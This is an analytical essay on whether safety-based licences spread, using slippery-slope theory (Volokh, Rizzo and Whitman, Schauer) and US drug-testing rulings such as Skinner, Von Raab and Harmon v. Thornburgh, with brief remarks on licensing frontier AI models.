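# Do safety-based licences spread? The slippery-slope objection from drug testing to advanced AI

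## Slippery-slope arguments and safety licences

Safety-based licensing requires people to show that they will not endanger others before they may hold a role or run a system. Driving licences, pilots' medical certificates and compulsory drug tests for railway crews work this way, and in recent years lawmakers and some AI companies have proposed the same for the most capable AI systems. The justification is preventing harm to third parties. For example, a train driver who misses a signal can kill passengers who had no say in who drove them.

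Many critics accept that much but object to what may come next. They ask why a government that may test train drivers for drugs should not also test the crossing guards who stop traffic for schoolchildren, and then mechanics, ticket clerks and teachers. This is a slippery-slope argument, the claim that a first step, acceptable in itself, makes a later and worse step more likely. Defenders of a licence usually answer with a limiting principle, a reason that justifies the first step and also shows where to stop.

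### When a test works like a licence

A state licenses an activity by banning it for everyone except people who meet a condition. A compulsory test for a job has the same structure, even if nobody issues a certificate. Railway workers, for example, lose their jobs if they refuse to give a sample or fail any of the repeated tests. They have to prove they are fit for work even when nobody has a reason to suspect them individually, which is why lawyers call such testing "suspicionless".

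The type of test matters because a urine test detects past drug use, while an impairment test measures whether a worker is fit now. A urine test finds traces that remain after the body breaks a drug down. These can linger for days after the effect has worn off, or for weeks in heavy cannabis users, so a positive result does not show that the worker was unfit at the controls. An exhausted or ill worker who has taken no drugs will pass. An impairment test, such as timing a worker's reactions at the start of a shift, can catch the exhausted worker and lets through the one who smoked cannabis on Saturday and is sober on Monday.

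A rule based on danger at work gives an employer little reason to police drug use on days off. A urine test can detect that use too, so it can also serve other purposes, such as enforcing discipline or simply expressing disapproval of drug use. Those purposes apply to every job, so testing could spread beyond the dangerous ones.

### A claim about causes

The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, counts as a slippery slope any situation in which decision A, which you may find appealing, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. That makes the argument a prediction, and one can write down what it would have to establish. The cost that the slope adds to A is

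(probability of B if A happens − probability of B if A does not happen) × harm of B.

Suppose that testing train drivers raises the chance of testing all railway staff within twenty years from 10 to 30 per cent. The expected harm of the drivers' programme then includes a fifth of the harm of universal testing, and its supporters have to weigh that against the accidents it prevents. If the chance were 30 per cent either way, its expected harm would include none of the harm of universal testing, even if universal testing came later. Volokh also allows that blocking a modest measure may provoke a backlash that produces the result its opponents feared.

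Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) point out in *The Slippery Slope Argument* that most critical thinking textbooks list the slippery slope as a fallacy. It is one when the speaker treats the final outcome as certain or doesn't explain how the first step would lead to it. Long chains are weak because the probabilities multiply, so five steps with an 80 per cent chance each have only about a 33 per cent chance of all happening. But an argument that explains the route and gives it a sensible probability is an ordinary forecast, and its quality depends on the evidence.

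Ordinary readers seem to judge slippery-slope arguments roughly by how likely and how bad the predicted outcome is. In their first experiment, Corner and colleagues gave 60 psychology students four short arguments, on topics ranging from identity cards and voluntary euthanasia to postal deliveries at houses with vicious dogs. They varied how plausible the route to the bad outcome was and how bad the outcome would be. Both factors affected the ratings. Students found the arguments most convincing when the outcome was likely and very bad, and least convincing when it was unlikely and only moderately bad.

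A sceptic can still ask why anyone should give up a good decision now when people can refuse the bad one later. The economists Rizzo and Whitman give three replies in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003). First, the earlier decision changes later incentives. Once taxpayers pay for motorcyclists' injuries, for example, regulating riders looks like a way to save public money. California began requiring all motorcyclists to wear helmets in 1992 partly for this reason, since fewer than half of hospitalised riders had private insurance. Second, people who have accepted one argument find it harder to reject a similar one. Third, and most important in their view, the people who promise to stop later will not be the ones making the later decision.

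The legal scholar Frederick Schauer had made a related point in his 1985 article *Slippery Slopes*, and he extended it to a single decision-maker. In a passage that Volokh quotes, Schauer compares people who draft principles to people giving up smoking, who keep no cigarettes in the house. Both may foresee weaker moments when they will fail to apply a distinction that is clear to them today. Schauer was not an enthusiast for slippery-slope arguments, and he thought that exaggerated versions had made it easy for clever people to sneer at all of them. For licensing, his point implies that a clear line between drivers and crossing guards settles little unless later legislators, managers and judges are likely to draw the line there too.

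### Routes from the first step to the next

Volokh's main contribution was to replace the slippery-slope metaphor with a set of separate mechanisms, several of which can work without anyone changing their mind.

The simplest mechanism is cost. Volokh imagines a town in which 20 per cent of voters want no street cameras, 20 per cent want cameras whose tapes the police wipe every day, and 60 per cent want cameras with face recognition and a permanent archive. But three in ten people in each of the last two groups think the equipment costs too much. A proposal for the full system therefore gets 42 per cent and fails, while the modest system gets 56 per cent, which he assumes is enough. Once the cameras are up, the objection about money disappears and the full system passes with 60 per cent. The moderates who voted for wiped tapes have helped bring about the result they liked least. Drug testing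 also becomes cheaper to extend once it is in place, because a regulator that has hired laboratories, trained collectors and set up an appeals procedure for drivers can add signallers for little more than the price of the extra samples. Information, experience and new legal powers can lower the cost of the next step too.

When people flout a rule, support sometimes grows for a stricter one. In another of Volokh's hypothetical electorates, some voters think a marijuana ban slightly unwise but think open contempt for the law worse. If there were no ban already, a harsh one would get 50 per cent of the vote and a lenient one 60 per cent. Once the lenient ban has passed and people flout it, the harsh version also gets 60 per cent, because those voters prefer strict enforcement to a law that people ignore. Similarly, if workers swap urine samples, support could grow for unannounced tests and for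 having supervisors watch workers give samples, including among some people who never wanted testing.

Demands for equal treatment can widen a rule through a similar mix of preferences. A train driver who has to give a sample will ask why the dispatcher who routes the trains does not. Some people think testing only one of them is worse than testing both or neither. Once drivers are tested, these people can create a majority for testing dispatchers too. Where a constitution or statute requires equal treatment, a court can force the same change.

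The work of running a fine-grained rule also encourages wider testing. Deciding job by job whether a lapse could hurt somebody takes time and invites disputes, so a manager may find it simpler to test the whole depot. Volokh observes that an exception for "serious" crimes tends to grow because courts hesitate to tell a legislature that a crime it calls serious is not. Courts may be just as reluctant to reject a railway's claim that its yard clerk could endanger others.

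A law can also change people's attitudes. People who lack the time to study a question often treat a law's existence as evidence that it is sound, then apply its reasoning to new cases as they remember it, which may be more broadly than was intended. In 1979 the US Supreme Court let the police record the numbers a person dialled without a warrant, partly because telephone customers know that the company logs their calls. When Congress debated the tracking of email and web addresses in 2001, both sides mostly accepted the telephone ruling as correct, but they overlooked this reason, which did not fit the internet. A public used to drug tests for train drivers might likewise remember that "responsible jobs get tested" and forget that the tests were meant to protect passengers. Volokh expects this effect to be strongest where few people hold firm views and the subject seems to be one for experts,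 which describes advanced AI fairly well.

Lawyers mention precedent first, but Volokh is more sceptical of that argument than one might expect. A court that upholds drug tests for train drivers can write its reasons narrowly, so "this will set a precedent" is a weak objection on its own. The risk is that later judges will like the permission but find its limit arbitrary. They might keep the idea that public safety outweighs privacy and drop the requirement that many lives be at stake. Volokh thinks something like this happened in free-speech law, though there it expanded liberty. In his account, judges extended the protection of political advocacy to entertainment in 1948 and later to most sexual material, partly because they could not draw a workable line between them.

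Finally, political momentum comes from a group's reputation for winning. When a group gets a testing law for drivers passed, legislators who expect it to win again have less reason to resist its next bill. A compromise that gives each side something weakens this effect, because neither side can claim victory.

None of these routes operates everywhere. Volokh lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation and finds only two fairly plausible. Both work by making confiscation cheaper or legally easier. Confiscation did eventually follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, but he grants that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. The same caution applies to every licensing regime that grew after its introduction.

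### Vague boundaries

Rizzo and Whitman add a mechanism that depends on language. All possible cases can be placed on a scale from 1, the clearest case for acting, to 0, the clearest case against. Decision-makers treat two cases as alike if they lie less than 0.1 apart. They act in a case at 0.95, then in one at 0.9 because it resembles the first, then in one at 0.85 because it resembles the second. Eventually they act at 0.1, which nobody would have agreed to at the outset. Their mistake is to assume that the first case resembles the last because each resembles the next. In railway drug testing, the chain might run from driver to signaller to track inspector to crossing guard to car-park attendant. It can also run backwards. If the first ruling exempts the attendant, the same small steps could end by exempting the driver, so the outcome depends largely on which case arises first.

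Rizzo and Whitman expect slippery slopes to be more likely when decision-makers disagree about why a rule exists, when its central idea is vague, when the idea is clear but the facts needed to apply it are missing, and when the surrounding tradition of argument is open to new theories. The term "safety-sensitive role", for a job in which a brief lapse can cause serious harm to others, has at least two of these problems. "Brief" and "serious" have no precise thresholds, and few employers will have figures on how often a crossing guard's inattention injures a child.

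A fixed number or an appeal to purpose can stop the chain, but each has a weakness. A fixed number settles individual cases only as long as people will defend an arbitrary line. If the cut-off for some treatment is an IQ of 70, somebody will ask about 69. An appeal to purpose can do better, since a park that bans "vehicles" to protect pedestrians can still admit wheelchairs, but it works only if the purpose is clearer than the word it explains. Licensing uses both methods. Courts have asked for a nexus, a direct link between a worker's duties and the feared harm, and some AI laws set their threshold at a quantity of computation.

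Psychologists have tested whether a decision on a borderline case makes people more likely to decide the next case the same way. In a second experiment by Corner and colleagues, 60 students read about a fictional Finnish scheme that protected land with an "unusually high number" of large animal species. Areas with 114 and 149 species had failed to qualify, and areas with 224 and 259 had qualified. Half of the students then classified a new area with 179 species. Of the 15 who had learned that an area with 194 species qualified, 11 said the new one should qualify too, compared with none of the 15 who had learned that an area with 218 qualified. The other 30 students rated a slippery-slope argument that protecting one area would lead to protecting the area with 179 species. They found it more convincing when the first area had 194 species (average rating 4) than when it had 218 (2.6).

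Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, also found the shift within individuals. Forty students classified the 179-species area twice, first after hearing about the area with 218 species and then after hearing about the one with 194. A minority said yes the first time and half did the second time. In another test, which used crimes instead of numbers, 52 students judged the argument that a sentence of under 20 years for one kind of assault would lead to the same for assault with a gun. They rated the argument at 5.0 out of 10 on average when the first crime was assault with a knife, and at 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, concluded more generally that slippery-slope arguments are stronger when the two ends of the slope are more alike.

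These studies asked small samples of students to sort invented cases, so they are weak evidence about how legislatures behave. The Finnish result is also less alarming if the students who changed their answer were learning the rule, as they may simply have been. Nobody had told them where the threshold lay, so each decided case was evidence about it. When the protected case was 194, 179 was closer to it than to 149, the case that failed. When the protected case was 218, 179 was closer to 149.

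The appeal of a slippery-slope argument does not show that the slope is real. In *And the Next Thing You Know*, Anderson et al. (2025) ran 15 studies with samples from the United States, the Netherlands, Finland and Chile, and found that political conservatives rate such arguments as more logical than liberals do. They attribute the gap to conservatives' greater reliance on intuition. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a licensing bill would lead to wider licensing before either has checked whether earlier licences spread.

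### Slides and justified extensions

A licensing regime may widen because officials have learned something. If accident investigators find that dispatchers on drugs have caused train collisions, then testing dispatchers applies the original reason to people it always covered. A wider scope supports the slippery-slope objection only if the danger that justified the first version doesn't arise in the new cases, so that the extension rests on some other reason, such as setting an example or treating everyone alike.

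By this standard, the crossing guard is a harder case than the rhetorical question suggests, because a guard who waves children into the road at the wrong moment can get them killed. A test for guards might therefore be a fair application of the drivers' rule, whereas a ticket clerk's mistakes don't put lives at risk. The same standard applies to AI. Suppose a government licenses only frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest current level of ability, because they could help someone build a weapon. Extending the licence to weaker models is not a slide if testing shows that they can also give such help, but it is if they cannot.

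The lessons people draw from a first step can be wrong. Volokh describes how people credit a policy with improvements it did not cause. If railway accidents fall after testing begins, the reason may be better signalling, but supporters will still cite the figures as an argument for testing bus mechanics. It helps to ask who evaluated the first step and whether they had a stake in its success.

We therefore sort the cases by asking whom or what the regime covered at first, whom or what it covered later, what drove the change, and whether the original danger still explains the wider scope. We need the third answer to tell a causal slope from a mere sequence of events, and the fourth to tell a slide from a sound extension.

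### Searches without suspicion

In the United States, much of the evidence comes from court rulings on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It binds the government, and private employers only where the government compels or strongly encourages them to act. Taking blood, breath or urine for a test counts as a search. Police investigating a crime normally need a warrant based on probable cause, or at least some suspicion of the particular person, but the courts have made exceptions. The special needs doctrine, the exception that governs most drug-testing cases, allows some searches without individual suspicion when they serve a need beyond ordinary law enforcement and when requiring a warrant or suspicion would be impracticable. Judges then weigh the government's interest against the intrusion on privacy, as the Supreme Court did for railway workers and customs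 officers in 1989. Volokh would look for a slippery slope in exceptions like this one, because people can keep a rule in mind alongside one or two exceptions, but each further exception makes it easier to conclude that the exceptions have become the rule.

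## Railway workers and customs officers, 1989

Lower courts had ruled on compulsory drug tests for more than a decade before the Supreme Court did, and they disagreed. *Just Say Yes to Drug-Testing Legislation* (Pavlovich, 1989) reviews several early cases. In 1976 a federal appeals court let a public bus operator take blood or urine from drivers after serious accidents, partly because two supervisors first had to suspect the driver of being under the influence. In 1986 another appeals court let a state choose jockeys at random for urine tests, without any suspicion. But a New Jersey judge that year stopped the city of Plainfield from testing its firefighters en masse. The jockeys' case does not fit a simple account in which testing starts with train drivers and spreads outwards. The judges there stressed the integrity of racing, so at least one court had accepted a reason other than public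 safety three years before the Supreme Court ruled on train crews.

On 21 March 1989 the Supreme Court decided two cases, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote the majority opinion in both. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* the Court upheld tests for railway workers by seven votes to two. In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* it upheld tests for customs officers by only five to four. Justices Antonin Scalia and John Paul Stevens voted to uphold the railway tests but not the customs tests, and Scalia's explanation was largely about where such testing would stop.

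### The railway rules

The Federal Railroad Administration, the US railway safety regulator, based its rules on a record of accidents. By its count, alcohol or drugs contributed to 21 significant train accidents between 1972 and 1983, which killed 25 people, injured 61 and caused about $19 million of damage. The regulator blamed alcohol and drugs for another 17 deaths around rail vehicles. It also cited a 1979 study that found one worker in eight had drunk on duty at least once and 23 per cent of operating staff were problem drinkers.

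That makes 42 deaths in twelve years, a small number for a national industry. A contributing factor is also weaker than a cause, since a sober crew might have crashed too. And the 1979 study covered alcohol, not illegal drugs. Still, the regulator could point to actual collisions and deaths, which the Customs Service could not.

The rules had a compulsory part and an optional part, both described in the edited opinion in LibreTexts' *The Warrant Requirement*. Railways had to test after any train accident that killed someone, did at least $500,000 of damage to railway property, or released hazardous material and led to an evacuation or a reportable injury. They also had to test after a collision that caused a reportable injury or $50,000 of damage, and after any train incident that killed a railway employee on duty. The whole crew and any other covered worker directly involved went to an independent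 medical facility to give blood and urine. The regulator relied mainly on the blood, which can show current impairment. It used the urine for workers who reached the clinic after the drug had left their bloodstream. Anyone who refused could not do covered work for nine months, but could ask for a hearing.

The optional part let railways order breath or urine tests after certain rule violations, such as speeding or disobeying a signal, and after a reportable accident if a supervisor had reasonable grounds to think that the worker had contributed to it. A supervisor who smelled alcohol on someone could order a breath test. A urine test for suspected impairment required two supervisors, and if they suspected a drug, one of them had to be trained to recognize the signs. A railway that wanted to use a result to discipline a worker also had to offer a blood test. If the worker declined, the railway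 could presume impairment from drug traces in the urine, although the regulator evidently knew that past use does not prove present impairment.

Railway workers had to give a sample only after something had gone wrong, though in many cases nobody had to suspect the particular worker of having taken anything. The regulator added random testing later.

### From the locomotive to the "momentary lapse"

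The railway unions had won in the appeals court, which required some reason to suspect an individual before testing and objected that the tests could not measure current intoxication. Kennedy found that the Fourth Amendment applied even though private railways collected the samples, because the government had encouraged, endorsed and taken part in the programme. He treated each test as a search, and noted that urine can also reveal pregnancy, epilepsy or diabetes. He then applied the special needs doctrine, because the regulator wanted to prevent accidents rather than collect evidence for prosecutions.

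Kennedy thought a warrant would add little, because the rules already settled who gave samples and when, leaving a judge almost nothing to check. The workers' bodies would also keep eliminating the alcohol or drugs during the time it took to get a warrant.

Testing workers without individual suspicion needed more justification. Kennedy allowed such searches only where they intrude very little on privacy and where waiting for suspicion would put an important public interest at risk. He considered breath tests a minor intrusion but conceded that urine tests would raise more than minimal privacy concerns in most settings. He noted, however, that workers gave samples in a medical setting, to people who did not work for the railway, and that the rules did not require anyone to watch them directly. He gave more weight to the fact that the government had long regulated railways closely for safety,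 including the health and fitness of their staff, so he thought railway workers could expect less privacy than other people.

On the public interest, Kennedy wrote that these workers have duties so risky to others that "even a momentary lapse of attention can have disastrous consequences". He compared them to people with routine access to dangerous nuclear plants, who can also cause great loss of life before a supervisor notices anything wrong. This momentary lapse test has two parts, the size of the harm and its speed. An accountant on drugs might ruin a pension fund, but colleagues would have weeks to spot the errors and grow suspicious, whereas they may have only seconds after a train driver misses a signal. Speed explains why Kennedy would not wait for suspicion, since in some jobs the harm happens before anyone has time to become suspicious.

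He added that workers who know they will be tested after an accident have a reason to stay sober. The results also help investigators find the cause, and a clean result points them towards faulty equipment or poor training. The scene of a serious crash is chaotic, and evidence would disappear while investigators worked out whom to suspect.

Kennedy replied to the complaint about intoxication that a test result can be useful without settling the question, and that urine was only a supplement to blood. He also said that the rules aimed to deter drug use as well as to detect impairment. This last reply makes the programme harder to confine, because urine tests are quite good at discouraging drug use in train drivers or anyone else, even if they are poor at finding impaired drivers. Kennedy kept the link to safety by writing about drug use on duty or while subject to call, although the tests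 also discourage use on days off.

*Skinner* was already a large step because, according to the encyclopedia entry *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives Association 489 U.S. 602 (1989)*, the Court had never before approved a search of the body without individual suspicion, except on arrest or in prison.

### Three kinds of customs job

The US Customs Service wanted a urine test from anyone moving into a job that involved intercepting illegal drugs, carrying a gun or handling classified material. The case concerned existing employees who sought such posts. The Service told them about the test in advance, and they produced a sample in a lavatory stall while an observer listened outside. If the initial screen was positive, the laboratory ran a second kind of test, and an employee who failed both could have another laboratory check the same sample. Prosecutors could not use the result without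 the employee's consent.

The customs programme was closer to a licence than the railway rules were. Railway workers gave samples after an accident or a broken rule, and the results might help to explain what had happened. Customs employees had to pass a test to qualify for a post, and a clean result did not guarantee that they would be sober on duty a year later.

The Service also had little evidence of a drug problem. Its commissioner described it as largely drug-free and expected very few positive results. The union's lawyer told the justices that no more than 5 of 3,600 employees, or about one in 700, had tested positive.

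The majority upheld the tests for drug interdiction and armed posts but did not rule on testing for posts involving classified material. Mirga (1989), in *High Court Says Drug-Test Rules Are Permissible*, reported that this last group included student interns and messengers. Kennedy could not tell from the record whether all of them had access to sensitive documents, so the Court sent the question back to the appeals court. This limit was narrow, because the majority doubted whether everyone in the group fitted the reason for testing but did not reject the reason. Testing only people who did read classified material might well have been upheld.

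### Scalia's demand for evidence

According to the companion entry *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab 489 U.S. 656*, Scalia had accepted suspicionless testing in *Skinner* because of the danger to the public and the link between drugs and accidents. He found nothing comparable at the Customs Service and complained, as Mirga reported, that the Service could not connect employees' drug use to "even a single instance" of bribe-taking, poor aim, unsympathetic law enforcement or leaked secrets. The majority had mentioned that nine officers had died in the line of duty since 1974 and that the Service had removed several for accepting bribes. Those facts show that the work was dangerous and that some officers were corrupt, but not that drug use contributed to either.

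In effect, Scalia wanted evidence that people in a job use drugs, and that their drug use hurts others, before the government tests workers it does not suspect. The railway regulator could supply both, at least roughly. But his standard was not especially strict. In a 1995 opinion, he noted that the railway findings covered the industry nationwide and did not prove a problem at the particular railways whose workers faced tests. An agency could presumably meet the standard for many other jobs by commissioning a survey and collecting accident reports.

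Scalia then asked why a largely drug-free service would test its staff at all. He thought the only plausible explanation was the commissioner's stated wish to "set an important example" in the national struggle against drugs. He called the result an "immolation of privacy and human dignity" and said that symbolism could not justify an otherwise unreasonable search. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1989) also found the dissenters' reasoning in the customs case more compelling than the majority's.

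The charge of symbolism matters because if setting an example is enough to justify testing, testing can spread to any public employee, however safe their work. Prominent employees can set a better example than customs officers. Georgia later tried to test candidates for state office, and the Court struck down that law in 1997. Reason's *Pissing Contest* recounts that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg described the need for the law as symbolic, and that this time Scalia was in the majority.

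### Which workers would come next

Scalia's slippery-slope argument was mainly about guns. Had the Court approved tests only for officers assigned to intercept drugs, he wrote, it would still have been wrong, but the damage would have been limited because few public employees do that work. Carrying a gun is far more common, and it justifies testing only because an impaired person with a gun may hurt someone, which is also true of many other jobs. He listed "automobile drivers, operators of other potentially dangerous equipment, construction workers, school crossing guards" in a passage reproduced in History News Network's *Scalia on Drug Testing and the Dangers of "Symbolic" Acts*. He thought the classified-material category was just as broad, because the reasoning behind it would justify testing every federal employee with a security clearance.

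Scalia argued that the majority's reason already covered these people as a matter of logic, whether or not anyone planned to test them. Kennedy could have avoided this by writing his reasons narrowly, as Volokh would later point out, and Scalia complained that he had not.

Scalia's list is less alarming than it looks, because some of the people on it clearly meet the *Skinner* test. A school bus driver or a crane operator above a busy street can, like a train driver, kill several people in a moment. Scalia could object to testing them only on the ground that evidence was lacking, and an agency might find that evidence. Construction workers are too mixed a group to judge together, since some work at height above other people and some lay carpet. A crossing guard's mistake would kill far fewer people than a train crash can, and Kennedy did not say how big a disaster has to be to meet the test.

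The prediction could also come true only if officials wanted to test more people, and in 1989 many did. The Interior Department had announced plans to test teachers and other staff in its schools for Native American children, although a judge had blocked them. The Education Department intended to test about 200 employees, from presidential appointees to chauffeurs. The Interior plans were announced and blocked before the rulings, so the rulings cannot have caused them. A 1986 presidential order for a drug-free federal workplace better explains the general push for testing, though the rulings may have added to it. Pavlovich notes that within days of the rulings the federal housing department promised a testing programme within a month, and the attorney general, Dick Thornburgh, suggested that the government would review all its testing plans in light of the decisions.

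Another case that Pavlovich describes shows how people can use comparisons between jobs to challenge the limits of a testing programme. In 1988 a federal judge in New Jersey heard a challenge to drug testing in the state's prisons, which tested recruits at random but tested serving officers only on individual suspicion. A recruit complained that the officers were treated more leniently. The officers complained that civilian staff who dealt regularly with inmates did not face even suspicion-based tests. The judge rejected both complaints, so the demand for equal treatment did not force the state to test more people. But the judge told the officers that a state may move one step at a time, and supported that answer by inferring that the department would widen the programme later. The judge thus treated the expected expansion as a reason to accept the programme as it stood.

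### Marshall's objection to balancing

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justice William Brennan, dissented in both cases. Marshall objected to weighing the public interest against privacy at all, while Scalia was willing to do so but thought the Customs Service had shown too little public interest to justify its testing.

He looked at the earlier special needs cases. In 1985 the Court had allowed a school official to search a pupil's purse after learning that she had been smoking. In 1987 it considered a search of a hospital employee's office during an investigation into his conduct, and it approved a search of a probationer's home after a detective suggested that there were guns inside. In each case, officials searched the property of a particular person they suspected. *Skinner* extended the exception to searches of people's bodies and no longer required suspicion of a particular person.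 *Von Raab* went further, because the government could not show a drug problem even in the workforce as a whole. Each case resembles the one before it fairly closely, but the last has little in common with a search of one pupil's purse. Over four years, the cases formed the kind of chain that Rizzo and Whitman describe.

Marshall thought a balancing test would let judges give too much weight to whatever policy seemed urgent at the time. He preferred that courts ask, in a fixed order, whether there was a search, whether officials had a warrant or a recognised excuse for not having one, whether they had probable cause or at least some suspicion, and whether they carried out the search reasonably. He would have let railways take and store crews' blood and urine without a warrant, since the evidence would otherwise vanish. But properly stored samples keep, so he would have required a warrant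 before anyone analysed them.

Pavlovich found this persuasive, and it does answer Kennedy's point about chaos at the crash site. It is a weaker answer to another of Kennedy's points, that the regulator had found impaired workers seldom show any outward sign, even to a doctor. Investigators with enough time might therefore still find no reason to suspect a particular brakeman, and the sample that could explain the crash would stay sealed. Marshall would presumably have accepted that outcome. He also thought the programme failed even by the majority's method, because urine tests cannot measure impairment, prosecutors could obtain the samples, and the deterrent effect would be small.

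Marshall's prediction was broader than Scalia's. He wrote that the *Skinner* majority claimed to approve only post-accident tests of workers in safety-sensitive jobs, but that the damage to the Fourth Amendment was "not so easily cabined". On the same day, in *Von Raab*, the Court approved tests that did not depend on an accident. This is awkward for the majority, but it is not evidence that *Skinner* led to the customs tests, because the customs programme was already before the courts in 1986.

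The two dissenters offered different limiting principles. Scalia's depends on the facts, so the government may test more people as it gathers more evidence. Marshall's was meant to hold whatever the evidence, like the rule of Schauer's smoker who keeps no cigarettes in the house. Marshall's principle protects better against later misuse, but it would also have blocked the railway tests in the form that seven justices thought justified.

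### Kennedy's case for testing customs officers

Kennedy argued that people who take certain jobs should expect close checks. He mentioned the military, the intelligence services and the US Mint, where workers might expect to be searched when they leave each day. Officers who carry guns or confront smugglers should likewise expect questions about their "fitness and probity". Traffickers may offer them bribes, and the officers handle seized drugs that they could steal or use. Supervisors also can't watch much of their work day to day, as they could in an office, so drug use could go unnoticed for a long time.

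This reasoning is strongest for armed posts. An officer may have to decide instantly whether to shoot, which fits the momentary lapse test at least as well as driving a train. Kennedy wrote that the public should not have to bear the risk of an officer with impaired perception and judgment using deadly force. The fact that no drugged officer had yet shot a bystander is only slightly reassuring, since it would be odd to let a nuclear plant hire operators without checks until one caused a disaster.

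The reasoning is weaker for drug interdiction. Much of the feared harm is corruption, which is seldom a matter of momentary lapses, and a urine test would not detect a sober officer who takes bribes. The argument for testing therefore depends on a guess that drug users will sympathise with smugglers or need their money. That may be true of some, but the Customs Service had no examples.

The unions also pointed out that very few tests had come back positive. Kennedy replied that drug use was so widespread that the Service was unlikely to be immune, and that finding few offenders does not discredit a programme, since housing inspections and road checkpoints find few too. He was partly right, because a good deterrent leaves little to detect. But no result could count against the programme if a high rate would have shown that the Service needed testing and a low rate is taken to show nothing.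 The commissioner had expected a low rate before the tests could deter anyone, which suggests that the Service was mostly drug-free to begin with.

The unions also argued that drug users could beat a scheduled test by abstaining beforehand or tampering with the sample. Kennedy thought that many users would find it hard to abstain, that others would not know how long traces of a drug remain detectable, and that the collectors took adequate precautions against tampering.

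Pavlovich proposed a model bill to repair the law. It would have required an employer to have either individual suspicion or proof of an actual harm that testing the employee could reduce, which would have ended the customs programme. The bill covered every public employee, so only the evidence, not the type of job, would have limited testing. The ban would not have covered off-duty drug use unless it left someone impaired at work.

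### Four limits and how far they gave way

The two opinions contain four limits on suspicionless testing, although Kennedy did not set them out as a list.

| Limit | *Skinner* | *Von Raab* |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of harm | Train crashes that can kill many people | Shootings, and drugs entering the country |
| Immediacy | Disaster can strike before anyone notices impairment | The same for guns, but not for bribery |
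| Evidence | 21 accidents and 42 deaths with a link to alcohol or drugs | No documented drug problem among staff |
| Type of duty | Safety-sensitive railway work | Armed work and drug interdiction, with classified work undecided |

*Von Raab* loosened the evidence requirement most. The government no longer needed a record of harm, or even of drug use, in the workforce it wanted to test, and could cite a national drug problem instead. The type of duty also changed, which matters for later cases. The railway rules were about people who might be unfit to work safely, while the interdiction category added people whose honesty and commitment the government wanted to check. Those qualities matter in many jobs that put nobody in physical danger.

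The size and immediacy of the danger carried over better from the railway case to the customs case. Gunfire usually kills fewer people than a train crash, but it is just as sudden. Only the drug-interdiction category badly stretched the idea that a momentary lapse could cause disaster. The Court also refused to accept an agency's list of sensitive posts without checking who was on it. Lower courts soon had to decide how direct the link between a job and the danger must be, often in cases about federal employees who neither drove trains nor carried guns.

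## Government office workers and the requirement of a direct link to danger

The railway and customs programmes each covered a few kinds of job, but the president had already ordered much wider testing. In *Drug-Free Federal Workplace* (Executive Order 12,564), Reagan (1986) told the head of every executive agency to test employees in "sensitive positions" for illegal drugs. His list of these positions started with fairly definite groups, such as law enforcement officers, presidential appointees and people with access to classified information. It ended with any job that an agency head thought involved public safety, the protection of life and property, or "other functions requiring a high degree of trust and confidence".

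Most managers would probably say that their staff's jobs require trust and confidence. Agency heads could also decide how many people in sensitive positions to test. Reagan asked them to consider the danger that might follow if an employee did the job badly, but several of his reasons for a drug-free workplace had little to do with danger. He mentioned lost productivity and public confidence, and wrote that the government, as the country's largest employer, should "show the way". In the customs case, Scalia would criticise this wish to set an example.

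About three weeks before Reagan signed the order, Richard Willard, one of the lawyers working on it, wrote a memo about a proposal to give agency heads more say over which jobs counted as sensitive. Willard, who ran the Justice Department's civil division, argued that if agency heads could decide whether "1% or 50%" of their employees were sensitive, the government would find it harder to defend the link between drug use and job performance. The memo is in the Reagan Library's *Drug Policy Program July 1986* (1986). Willard wanted the order to protect any agency that wished to test, but he expected a vague category to do badly in court. The final order still let agency heads add positions of their own.

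Agencies used this freedom very differently. The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, heard many of the lawsuits that followed. According to its opinion in *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Cheney* (1989), the Army had chosen just over 9,000 of its 450,000 civilian employees for testing, or about 2 per cent. Some offices close to the president chose nearly everyone. In *Hartness v. Bush* (1990), a dissenting judge on the same court noted that two of the agencies in the case, including the office of the US Trade Representative, seemed to have designated every position.

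### Prosecutors and top secret clearances

The Justice Department planned random drug tests for all employees who prosecuted criminal cases, had access to grand jury proceedings or held a top secret clearance. Employees would learn of a test on the same day, preferably no more than two hours beforehand. Thirty-eight lawyers, three paralegals and an economist sued. The D.C. Circuit decided the case in *Harmon v. Thornburgh* (1989), its first ruling to work out what the Supreme Court's two decisions meant for office workers.

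Chief Judge Patricia Wald, who wrote the opinion, first considered whether it mattered that the testing was random. Customs officers had faced one test, and only if they asked for a new post, whereas a Justice Department lawyer could be tested any number of times and could avoid it only by giving up the job. Wald thought this difference could support a coherent theory, but that the Supreme Court had not encouraged one, having mentioned the point only in a footnote. She treated it as a factor that might decide a very close case, so a possible limit on how often the government could test people lost most of its force within months.

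Wald was much firmer about who could face a test. The department's broadest claim was that its interest in an honest workforce would justify randomly testing every federal employee. If that were right, she pointed out, the Supreme Court would not have needed to ask which customs employees handled classified material. She read the customs decision as requiring "a clear, direct nexus" between the nature of an employee's duty and the nature of the feared violation. That test covers an officer who intercepts drugs but not a lawyer who prosecutes price-fixing. Lawyers who prosecute drug dealers fell in between. They might sympathise with the people they prosecute, as a drug-using customs officer might, but they do not regularly work near seized cocaine. Wald left their case open until the department drew up a separate category for them.

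She also explained what makes a danger immediate. When an armed agent or a train driver makes a mistake, they have no chance to notice and correct it, and nobody else has time to step in. A prosecutor's mistake might eventually put the public at risk too, but only through a chain of later events. This test is easier to apply than the phrase "momentary lapse", because we can ask of any job whether someone could still prevent the harm after a mistake. In most office work, a supervisor or colleague could catch the mistake, or the worker could fix it in a second draft.

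The court still allowed tests for everyone with a top secret clearance, including people who had never seen a top secret document. Wald reasoned that the government grants these clearances in advance so that it can call on people at short notice, and that the Supreme Court had accepted a compelling interest in protecting "truly sensitive" information. She refused to extend this reasoning to all confidential information, since clerks, typists and messengers handle it too. The line was easy to apply, but it did not follow from her account of immediate danger. The main worry about a drug user with a clearance is blackmail, which takes time and gives others a chance to find out.

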